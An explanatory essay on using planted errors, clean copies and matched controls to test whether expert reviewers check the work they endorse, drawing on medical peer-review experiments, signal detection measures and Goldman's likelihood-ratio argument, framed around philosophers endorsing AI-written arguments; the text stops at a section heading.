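# Planted errors and control items as tests of whether expert reviewers check what they endorse

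## What a planted error can reveal about a reviewer

A planted error is a known flaw that an experimenter puts into a text before giving it to a reviewer. A reviewer who reports the flaw checked at least that part of the text. If she praises the text without mentioning the flaw, there is some reason to doubt that she checked. Medical journals have tried this on their own referees, and researchers have tried versions of it on mathematicians, doctors and programmers. The method is most useful in fields such as philosophy, where nobody can compare the reviewer's verdict with the facts afterwards.

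Suppose ten philosophers read an AI system's argument and all endorse it, meaning they state that it is correct, well argued, or worth publishing. Traffic will eventually test a bridge that an engineer has approved, but there is no similar test for a conclusion about personal identity or the ethics of promising. Someone who wants to know whether the argument is sound therefore has little besides the ten endorsements to go on.

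The case is close to current practice. Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht, estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. He notes in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that the figure varies with the detection software and its settings. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-written referee reports have also turned up. Svensson (2026) recounts in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written by Anthropic's model Claude in July 2026.

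### Why ten endorsements may count as one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second expert's agreement gives an onlooker further reason to believe something. He used the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the hypothesis.

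Take a guru and a blind follower. The follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so once the guru has spoken, the follower's agreement is certain and adds nothing. Goldman then loosens the case. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if that percentage is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In terms of endorsement, a second verdict carries extra weight only if

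P(second endorses | first endorses, argument sound) > P(second endorses | first endorses, argument flawed).

This condition can fail even when nobody copies anybody. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a woman who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the strut. Each method is right 90% of the time. She says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because one strut-watcher's verdict determines what all the others will say. Ten philosophers who separately and in good faith judge a piece by whether it reads like competent philosophy are in much the same position as the strut-watchers.

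Not everyone accepts the principle behind this. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, points out that someone who adopts another person's answer after double-checking it, or after satisfying herself that the source is reliable, adds something. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that the principle holds in general and thinks Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey's double-checker, at least, is consistent with the inequality above, because someone who double-checks is more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. But in her case, as in the guru's, the onlooker doesn't know how often these reviewers would have said yes to a bad argument.

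### Verification, deference and fluency

Verification means working through an argument's steps and sources to see whether they hold. Deference means accepting a conclusion because of who or what produced it. Fluency is how easily a text reads, and it can make people believe the text more without giving them any more reason to. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the black statements true more often than chance, regardless of whether the statements were true.

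Deference is more than laziness. Readers have limited time, and signals such as an author's expertise and a journal's imprimatur help them decide how far to trust the details. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls these signals "evidence about evidence" in a post excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). Good prose used to be such a signal too. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among preprints written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Their data stop in June 2024 and show only a correlation, but they give a reason to worry about reviewers who still read polish as a mark of care.

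All of these can produce the same glowing report on a single text. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing one thing about the text and holding the rest fixed.

| Change to the text | Reader who verifies | Reader who defers | Reader swayed by fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw goes in; author's name and prose stay | Endorses less often and points to the flaw | Endorses as before | Endorses as before |
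| The author's name changes; argument and prose stay | Endorses as before | Follows the name | Endorses as before |
| The prose gets clumsier; argument and name stay | Endorses as before | Endorses as before | Endorses less often |

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 American adults to rate the logic of short news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy. Some participants saw the comments labelled as written by a human, others saw them labelled as written by an AI or some mixture of the two, and others saw no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 under the AI label and 3.35 under the human label. Participants who believed that a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner. The label therefore seems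 to have changed how carefully people checked the comments, and a study that used only sound comments would have missed the effect. The participants were laypeople reading comments, not experts reading papers, and the instructions had introduced them to fallacies beforehand.

Presentation can similarly hide a flaw. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) used language models to reword fallacious arguments with an emotional framing, and people's scores at identifying the fallacies fell by about 14.5% relative to the originals.

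### What to compare the flawed text with

Reviewers often raise objections, and an objection to a flawed paper may have nothing to do with the flaw. For comparison, other reviewers receive a clean copy, which is the same text without the planted error. If a third of them object to step four in the clean copy, where it is correct, then the same rate of objection in the flawed copy is no evidence that reviewers detected the error. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applies the same idea to AI reviewers, comparing edits that break a paper's logic with edits that leave it intact.

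A clean copy is one kind of control item, a text of known quality that an experimenter mixes in with the others so that verdicts on it can serve as a baseline. Suppose philosophers endorse 70% of the AI-written arguments they read. They may be too easily impressed by AI, or they may be just as generous to any competent text. To find out which, the experimenter needs another kind of control item, a matched human-authored control. This is a human-written text on the same question, of similar length and style, which reviewers judge alongside the AI-written one. If both texts contain the same kind of error, the experimenter can also see whether reviewers check one less closely than the other.

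In philosophy, it is hard to establish that a text is of "known quality". A clean copy lacks the planted error but may still have many natural flaws, which the author made unknowingly and which nobody may have found yet. A sharp reviewer who finds one will look the same in the statistics as a reviewer who raised a false alarm.

### Counting the verdicts

With flawed and sound items in hand, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

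| | Reviewer endorses | Reviewer rejects or calls flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound item | Correct endorsement | False alarm |
| Flawed item | Miss | Detection |

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they reject or call flawed. A detection rate means very little alone, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw. Her false-alarm rate is also 100%, so her verdicts don't show which items are sound.

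A reviewer can also correctly reject a flawed item for a reason unrelated to the planted error. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment in which students received flawed AI suggestions for their writing, included a suggestion that relied on a made-up theory. In one group of 24 rejections, 18 were made only for other reasons, with no sign that the student knew the theory was fabricated. A careful experimenter therefore records why reviewers reject an item as well as whether they do. The example below assumes that everyone who rejects a flawed item does so because of the planted error.

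If two groups of reviewers both endorse 90% of sound items, but Group A endorses 80% of flawed items and Group B endorses only 20%, someone who saw only their reviews of sound items could not tell the groups apart.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of sound items | 90% | 90% |
| Endorsement of flawed items | 80% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
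| Effect of one endorsement on the odds of soundness | × 1.125 | × 4.5 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 2.12 |

The row on odds shows Goldman's likelihood ratio, which is the endorsement rate for sound items divided by the rate for flawed ones. It is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 for Group A and 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 for Group B. An endorsement multiplies the odds that an item is sound (the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed) by this ratio. An onlooker who starts at even odds (50%) should therefore move to about 53% after an endorsement from Group A and to about 82% after one from Group B.

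The chance that an endorsed argument is sound depends as much on the odds before review as on the multiplier. If one in ten AI-written arguments on a topic is sound, those odds are 1 to 9, and an endorsement from Group B raises the chance of soundness to only 33%.

If reviewers' mistakes are independent, the multipliers from their endorsements compound. Ten endorsements from Group A multiply the odds by about 3.2, which raises even odds to a 76% chance. Ten from Group B multiply them by more than three million. I would not trust either figure in practice, even when the reviews are unanimous, because a flaw subtle enough to fool one philosopher will tend to fool her colleagues. The more their mistakes overlap, the less the other nine endorsements add to the first.

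The last row of the table measures discrimination, meaning how well verdicts separate flawed from sound items whatever the reviewer's general strictness. It comes from signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. The theory supposes that each text leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion varies from text to text along a bell curve, and flawed texts have a curve of the same width that sits further to the right. The reviewer rejects whatever passes her threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

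d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. For Group A, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.44. For Group B, z(0.80) is 0.84, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed from sound at all.

Suppose an editor tells Group A to be tougher, and the group's detection rate climbs from 20% to 50% while its false-alarm rate climbs from 10% to 33%. The reviewers have lowered their threshold for reporting an error but are no better at telling errors from correct material, so d′ is still 0.44.

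### Three reasons for a miss

A detection rate shows how often reviewers miss errors but not why. Radiology has the best-developed account of the causes, because eye trackers can record where radiologists look. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine classified the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest x-rays. A miss was a search error if the radiologist's gaze never settled on the nodule, a recognition error if it rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed there longer. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. The time limit is crude, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, and *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* warns that it may misclassify some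 misses.

Readers of arguments can fail in corresponding ways. A referee may skip a step. She may read it closely but be unable to see that a word has changed its meaning between two premises. Or she may see the shift and think it unimportant because the author could repair it in a line. Only in the first case has she endorsed the argument without checking that part of it. Among the students who accepted flawed suggestions in *Think Before You Accept*, most of the written justifications were short and vague, which suggests that those students hadn't checked. A few students engaged closely with the suggestion and their own argument but still missed the flaw.

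Experts can look directly at something and still fail to notice it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment that inserted a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans. Of 24 radiologists searching the scans for small white nodules, 20 failed to notice the gorilla, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. Several radiologists have since objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, and a similar objection applies to planted errors generally. Part of expertise is knowing where not to look. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue, but that area contained 75% of the nodules. Sensible reviewers as well as careless ones would therefore miss an absurd error planted where philosophers never go wrong.

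Comments that reviewers write as they read are safer evidence of which steps they checked than what they recall afterwards. Wu and Wolfe give a reason for caution about later recall too. People who had viewed a scene for three seconds were no better at saying where they had looked than at guessing where someone else would have looked. Memory for reading an argument may be better, but nobody should assume so. The experimenter can also show reviewers the flawed step later and ask what they make of it. Some will see the problem at once, which suggests that they had passed over the step. Others will still see nothing wrong. A few will say that it doesn't harm the argument, and in philosophy they may be right, in which case the planted error was never a serious one.

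## Flawed manuscripts sent to medical journal reviewers

Serious errors are usually easier to agree on in medicine than in philosophy. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that later differences between the groups probably come from the treatment. Few medical researchers would dispute that the comparison fails if a doctor can steer the healthier patients into one group. Since the 1990s, editors of medical journals have planted such errors in manuscripts and sent the manuscripts to their own reviewers. On average, the reviewers reported between a quarter and about a third of the serious errors.

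Many reviewers who report few faults may not have checked the manuscript, which is the usual explanation, but a short list can have other causes. None of the three main studies included a sound manuscript for comparison.

### A migraine trial that never took place

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, tested whether a journal could use a fake paper to measure how well its reviewers perform. They wrote up an invented trial in which intravenous propranolol relieved acute migraine better than a placebo. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of these, 203 (78%) returned a review, and 199 recommended what the journal should do with the paper.

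| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

The reviewers missed about two thirds of the ten major errors. Those who wanted to accept the paper reported fewer than two on average, and those who wanted to reject it reported about four.

The most worrying result is that 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, which they could have checked using only the paper itself. A recommendation to reject the paper was also weak evidence that a reviewer had checked this. About 65 reviewers noticed the mismatch, but 117 recommended rejection. Even if everyone who noticed it voted to reject, at least 52 reviewers, or 44% of those who rejected the paper, did so without reporting that its conclusions didn't follow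 from its results.

Another 1998 study by Callaham, who had also worked on the migraine paper, tested whether people's reviews of a fake paper reflect how they review real ones. Editors had rated 4,161 ordinary reviews by 395 reviewers on a five-point scale, and 124 of those reviewers had also reviewed a fictitious manuscript. Reviewers with higher average ratings reported more of its flaws (a correlation of 0.53), and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. The test therefore measures something that editors also see in everyday reviews, although that could be either a habit of checking or a habit of writing long lists.

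Severity was a much worse guide. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance had little to do with how many flaws she found in the fictitious manuscript, so an editor who assumed that the harshest reviewers were the most careful would often have been wrong. This pattern in the journal's records illustrates the difference between a reviewer's threshold for acceptance and her discrimination.

### Hidden names and signed reports

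Fiona Godlee and two colleagues ran a similar test in 1998 for a different purpose. Many people thought it unfair that reviewers knew who had written a paper while authors didn't know who had reviewed it, and Godlee wanted to see whether changing this would improve reviews. The team took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted, added eight areas of weakness and sent it to 420 reviewers in five groups.

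Groups 1 and 2 received the paper without the authors' names, while groups 3 and 4 saw the names. Only groups 1 and 3 had to sign their reports. Group 5 received the paper in the journal's usual way, with the names showing and a request for anonymous comments. Its members differed from group 4 only in not knowing they were part of a study.

The team received 221 reports, a return rate of 53%. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. The means were 1.7 for group 1, 2.1 for group 2, 1.8 for group 3, and 1.9 for groups 4 and 5 combined. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports helped them find errors. If reviewers missed errors because they felt unaccountable, signing should have made a difference.

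According to HowStuffWorks, no reviewer in this study found more than five of the errors, and 16% found none. The maximum of five is not as bad as it sounds. If every reviewer had the same one-in-four chance of reporting each error, independently of the others, only about one in 240 would report more than five, so we would expect about one at most among the 221 reviewers. The 16% is more informative, because under the same assumption only about 10% would report none. Some reviewers evidently did much less than the average suggests, or at least wrote much less down.

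Knowing who had written the paper didn't affect how many weaknesses reviewers found, but it may have made them more likely to recommend rejection. The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were half as high when she didn't know who had written it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 means no effect, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Three test papers at the BMJ

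The largest study of this type, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), gave several hundred *BMJ* reviewers three flawed papers to review. The researchers started with published reports of randomised trials, all about ways of organising clinical work, a subject chosen so that any medical reviewer could follow it. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and any mention of where the studies took place, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. They told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study, gave them the journal's standard guidance and asked for a review within three weeks.

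Two researchers then counted the planted errors each reviewer had reported, without knowing which group the reviewer was in. Their counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, so disagreement about what counts as reporting an error can't explain the results.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report the results for all 607 reviewers who entered the trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in the first paper (29%), 2.71 of nine in the second (30%) and 3.0 of nine in the third (33%).

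The rise across the three papers does not show that practice made the reviewers better. Some had received training before they saw the second paper, and the papers may have differed in difficulty. Weaker reviewers also tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, and 58% recommended rejection. Those who continued had found 2.67 in the same paper, and 70% had recommended rejection. The average among those who continued therefore hardly changed between the first paper and the second.

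Dropout also suggests that these figures overstate how well reviewers in general perform. Only 48% of the reviewers whom the team assessed for the trial were eligible and agreed to take part, and in Godlee's study nearly half never sent a report. If reviewers who decline or never report are like those who left the *BMJ* trial early, the average reviewer on a journal's list would do somewhat worse than the published means. But people who refuse an unpaid experiment may still review real manuscripts conscientiously.

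An average of 2.58 could come from reviewers who all found two or three errors, or from a mixture of some who found five and some who found none. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally likely to report any given error, and each reviewer's reports had been independent of one another, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4, so the reviewers differed by more than chance would produce. With this much variation, "reviewers do not check" is too blunt a description of the group.

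Some errors were also much easier to find than others. Reviewers reported biased randomisation most often in all three papers, and were worst at noticing errors about the context of the study rather than its procedures. One plausible reason is that medical researchers learn to check routinely for biased randomisation, whereas they may notice a fault in how a paper presents its background only if they know the earlier research or go and read it.

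This unevenness limits how much an editor gains by asking more people. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of reporting every error, together they would report 66% of the errors on average. Suppose, hypothetically, that three of the nine errors are easy, with a 60% chance each, and six are hard, with a 15% chance. Each reviewer still reports 30% on average, but the three together report only 57%. They report nearly all the easy errors, often more than once, but well under half of the hard ones. The real errors also varied in difficulty, and the same would presumably be true of errors in an argument read by philosophers.

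### Why reviewers who rejected the papers found more

For each of the three *BMJ* papers, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had reported the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers, who also reported fewer errors overall. Reviews of the migraine paper showed the same pattern.

The link between finding more errors and recommending rejection has three possible explanations. Most obviously, finding errors may lower a reviewer's opinion of the paper. A reviewer who already dislikes the paper may also search for more faults to justify her report. Or some reviewers may be more thorough, or better at statistics, and so both find more errors and reject more often. Nobody assigned reviewers at random to reject or accept, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

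In ordinary reviewing, the faults reviewers list seem to be only part of why they reject a paper. *Academic Primer Series*, a guide to research on peer review, summarises a study by Bordage of 151 manuscripts submitted to a medical education conference. Reviewers rated eight aspects of each paper, such as design and writing, and then gave an overall recommendation. Nearly two fifths of the reviewers recommended rejection without marking any of the eight aspects as unsatisfactory. They may have been adding up several mediocre ratings, or responding to something the form didn't ask about.

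Some reviewers noticed and reported the biased randomisation but still did not recommend rejection. Either they thought the authors could repair it, which is hard once a trial is over, or they gave it less weight than the researchers did. In the terms used for radiologists, this is a decision error. Counting only recommendations would have grouped these reviewers with those who never noticed the problem.

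### How much training helps

The *BMJ* team also tested whether reviewers would miss fewer errors if they were taught what to look for. After the first paper, one group had a full day of face-to-face training on what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received a self-taught package by post, based on the same materials, and a control group received no training. Reviewers were sent the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

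| Group | Major errors reported, second paper | Major errors reported, third paper | Recommended rejection, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Face-to-face training | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more of the nine planted errors in the second paper. The gap between trained and untrained reviewers was smaller on the third paper, and it was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores and the number of comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers did better on the third paper than on the second. The trained reviewers' scores did not fall, so the smaller gap is not evidence that they forgot their training.

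The reviewers' own sense of whether they had become more careful was a poor substitute for testing them. Of the people who attended a workshop and answered the question, 81% thought their reviews would improve, as did 82% of those who used the package. On a five-point scale of review quality, the self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the control group on the second paper, but the team had decided beforehand that a difference under 0.4 would make no practical difference to an editor.

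Longer education may improve reviews more. Van Rooyen, Godlee and others analysed 286 pairs of reviews (Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*, 1997) and found that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics received ratings a quarter of a standard deviation higher. A doctorate, a senior academic post or long experience as a referee made no detectable difference, which weighs against choosing reviewers by seniority. However, people who have studied statistics may differ in other ways, and the ratings measured the general quality of a review, not the number of errors found.

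Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, looked at all the randomised trials of reviewer training up to April 2022. Its review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, includes ten trials and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. It reports low-certainty evidence from a single trial of 418 reviewers that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These numbers match the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, with the two trained groups combined, so this is almost certainly the same evidence rather than a second confirmation. In two other trials, reviewers received emails reminding them to check items on a reporting checklist. The reminders probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported those items.

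The weak effect of training does not show why reviewers miss errors. A day's teaching may be too little to make someone good at spotting flaws in a trial, and it does not give a busy doctor more time. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes longer programmes and calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts. The latter is close to what Baxt and colleagues had in mind.

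### Reviewers who stop after a fatal flaw

All these counts assume that reviewers write down every error they notice, but one of the *BMJ*'s reviewers has said that she didn't. Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, had argued in *Times Higher Education* that peer review doesn't work. He cited a paper, apparently from Godlee's study, with eight planted errors, of which no reviewer had spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter printed in Times Higher Education's *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015) that she had reviewed the paper without knowing it was a test. She had told the journal that it had several fatal flaws, listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list.

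Greenhalgh thinks that many reviewers would have done the same, dismissing the paper in a short paragraph and returning to their other work. If the three flaws she listed were among the eight planted ones, she did better than the average reviewer, but she would appear in the data to have missed the other five.

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in the *BMJ* trial, where some reviewers may have stopped reporting errors once they had enough to justify rejecting the paper. Reviewers may therefore have noticed more errors than they reported. If they also stopped reading, they had a good reason to leave the rest unchecked, since a reviewer who has shown that a trial's randomisation failed has little need to go through its tables.

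Early stopping could have hidden a good deal of competent checking. On the most generous assumptions, all 117 reviewers who rejected the migraine paper noticed all ten major errors but didn't list them all, while the other 82 listed every major error they noticed. The average reviewer would then have noticed 70% of the major errors instead of 34%. The real figure is presumably much closer to 34%, because it is hard to believe that everyone who rejected the paper had found every major error.

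The reviewers who wanted to accept the migraine paper reported 17% of its major errors, and those who wanted revisions reported 30%. Reviewers who rejected it may have stopped listing errors once they found a fatal flaw, but that does much less to excuse the other two groups. A reviewer who recommends acceptance doesn't believe she has found a fatal flaw, and one who asks for revisions has every reason to mention serious problems, since the authors need to know what to fix.

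For the same reason, early stopping is less of a problem in a study of philosophers who endorse an AI system's argument. Such a study focuses on the endorsers, and an endorser can't say that she left out the decisive objection because she had already given another one.

Looking only at endorsers, however, understates how well reviewers did overall, because those who found many errors mostly recommended rejection. The 15 people who accepted the migraine paper missed 83% of its major errors, but they were less than 8% of those who gave a recommendation. The share rises to 41% if requests for revision count as partial endorsements. Judged by their recommendations, the reviewers did considerably better than their lists of errors suggest, and the *BMJ* reviewers did better still. Even without training, 76% of them wanted to reject the second paper.

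Early stopping is less likely to distort the training results than the averages. Reviewers were randomly assigned to training, so the habit of stopping early should have been about equally common in every group at the start. If anything, it would make training look less useful than it was, because more of the trained reviewers recommended rejection and so had a reason to stop listing faults.

Two other features of these studies could have lowered the scores. Godlee and the *BMJ* team both started from real papers, which probably had flaws of their own. A reviewer who made four correct criticisms of the original study but mentioned none of the planted errors would have scored zero. In the *BMJ* trial, some reviewers also discovered through literature searches that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed that the papers must be good, while others guessed that someone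 had tampered with them and looked harder. The first group deferred to a journal, and the second group's reaction shows how easily a test can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

### No sound paper for comparison

Early stopping makes reviewers look worse than they are, but the lack of a clean copy could make them look better, because they might make some of their complaints about any trial. More than 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers who rejected the papers criticised the randomisation, but nobody knows how many would have criticised it in the original versions, before the researchers tampered with it.

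The study also doesn't show how often reviewers would have recommended accepting a sound paper. They recommended accepting the flawed migraine paper 7.5% of the time. If they would also have accepted 7.5% of sound papers without changes, an acceptance gives no evidence that a paper is sound. If they would have accepted 30% of sound papers, an acceptance multiplies the odds of soundness by four. The study can't distinguish between these cases, so it can't show how much weight an editor should give to a reviewer's approval.

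The self-taught training package increased the rate of rejection from 76% to 92% on a paper that deserved rejection. However, teaching reviewers to find fault may simply make them readier to reject any paper, including good ones. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of earlier trials, notes that the link between recommending rejection and reviewing well is poorly understood. The trained reviewers also reported more errors, which suggests that they learned something, but without a sound paper for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the change in their verdicts came from what they learned.

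One later study did count complaints about sound material, though the flaws in its manuscripts had not been planted. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. After an online training module, each used an online checklist to assess one real manuscript. The checklist asked whether the manuscript properly reported eight things, such as how the researchers had assigned patients and what harms had occurred. It also asked whether the authors had switched their primary outcome, meaning that the paper's main outcome was not the one they had registered in advance. For comparison, the team combined the first-round reports on each manuscript from the journals' usual reviewers. Pairs of experienced researchers decided the right answers.

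The table shows the measures from the migraine and *BMJ* examples for both kinds of flaw, and adds the false-alarm rates those studies lacked. The last two rows in each half follow from the published rates.

| | Usual reviewers | Novices with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **Incomplete reporting** | | |
| Detection rate | 20% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 39% |
| Effect of no complaint on the odds of soundness | × 0.96 | × 4.4 |
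| d′ | −0.10 | 1.36 |
| **Switched primary outcome** | | |
| Detection rate | 11% | 61% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 23% |
| Effect of no complaint on the odds of soundness | × 1.1 | × 2.0 |
| d′ | 0.83 | 1.02 |

For incomplete reporting, the usual reviewers complained slightly more often about items that were complete than about items that were not. Their silence on an item therefore gave an editor no reason to think it was complete. This is a worse result than any in the planted-error studies, and a detection rate of 20% alone would not have revealed it. The reviewers had excuses, since nobody had asked them to check these eight items, and the experts who set the right answers ignored any gap that would not seriously hinder someone combining the trial with others. A reviewer who asked for a harmless missing detail would therefore have raised a false alarm.

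The novices with the checklist did far better on these items, but they also flagged 39% of the items that were fine. An editor who relied on them would catch most of the gaps but would also send authors many needless requests.

The results for switched outcomes are harder to interpret. The novices caught 61% of the switches and the usual reviewers only 11%, yet the two values of d′ are close. This would mean that the checklist mostly made people quicker to raise an alarm, if every reviewer had some degree of suspicion about every paper, as d′ assumes. But finding a switched outcome requires looking up the trial in a public register and comparing the entry with the paper. The usual reviewers' numbers are what one would expect if few of them opened the register and those who did were nearly always right. The sample of switched outcomes was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the usual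 reviewers' detection rate runs from 3% to 26%. Still, this is the best evidence in the medical studies for the claim that reviewers do not check. Every manuscript in the sample was later published, so the low detection rate is unlikely to be due to reviewers finding a fatal flaw and stopping there.

The novices' success also shows that the task was not especially difficult, since people with no experience of reviewing trials could do it fairly well when a form told them to look for flaws. This is a reason to distinguish what reviewers can find from what they do find without prompting. A philosopher given a list of suspicious steps may catch an error she would have missed in a normal reading, but that would be little evidence of how she came to endorse the last argument she approved.

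## Identical manuscripts that differ only in result or author

The medical editors who planted errors without a sound manuscript for comparison could not tell how many of the complaints they received were related to those errors. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by writing two versions of one manuscript that contain the same errors in the same places and differ in only one feature, such as the result or the authors' names. She then gives each reviewer one version at random. If reviewers report more of the errors in one version, either the changed feature or chance is responsible.

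Some reviewers will report a planted error by accident, because they make the same criticism of every trial. If these stock criticisms are equally common in both versions, they cancel out when the experimenter subtracts one version's count of reported errors from the other's. The comparison therefore shows how the result or author affects scrutiny, even when neither count accurately measures how much reviewers noticed. It can't show how the reviewers would have treated a sound paper, since both versions contain the errors.

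Real submissions are a poor substitute for identical manuscripts. *Publication Bias in Orthopaedic Research* graded the findings of 855 manuscripts submitted to a surgical journal as positive, neutral or negative, and recorded which ones the journal accepted. But manuscripts with positive findings may also differ in quality from the others, and nobody knows how many errors each one contained.

### One trial with two results

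Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, used this design on the reviewers of two orthopaedic journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. They invented a trial in which 3,308 patients received antibiotics before surgery and half continued receiving them for another 24 hours. In the positive version of the manuscript, one regimen led to fewer infections, while in the no-difference version the two did equally well.

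Seth Leopold, the surgeon who led the project, chose the question because his colleagues were still arguing about it, so either answer would matter to patients. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, a report on his conference talk, both versions contained the same five subtle errors. Reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript during the year and could opt out, but nobody told them which manuscript it was. Of the 238 reviewers assigned a version, 210 returned a review.

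| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors reported, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The methods sections were word for word the same. All three differences were too large to put down to chance.

Reviewers reported twice as many errors when the trial found no difference, but they missed most of the errors in both versions, 83% in the no-difference paper and 92% in the positive one. Reviewers of the positive version reported an average of 0.41 planted errors each, so at most 41% of them reported any. Since 97.3% recommended publication, at least 56% must have done so without reporting any errors.

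These scores are lower than the *BMJ* reviewers' score of about 30%, but the two tests weren't equally hard. The *BMJ* team planted major faults such as biased randomisation, whereas Leopold's team hid small mistakes in a paper meant to look good. Recommending publication may even have been the right verdict on a large, well-designed trial with five correctable mistakes, but the reviewers failed to mention those mistakes.

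The preference for the positive version was much stronger at one journal than at the other.

| | Positive version recommended | No-difference version recommended | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% | 20.4 (2.6 to 161.7) |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% | 3.4 (0.6 to 18.2) |

Emerson and colleagues conclude that the bias was present at the first journal but not the second. This is too strong, because the interval for the second journal, 0.6 to 18.2, is compatible with a large bias there too. Whether the journals differed depends on the measure. The gap was 27 percentage points at the first and 7 at the second, and with about fifty reviewers per group, chance would not often produce such a contrast. But the two odds ratios are so imprecise that chance could easily explain the difference between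 them. Many of the reviewers worked for both journals, so any real difference probably didn't come from the reviewers. The team guesses that it had to do with how surgeons have historically seen the two journals.

Reviewers at a psychology conference also showed a small preference for positive results in an experiment that Neuroskeptic describes in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*.

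### Why reviewers reported more errors in the no-difference paper

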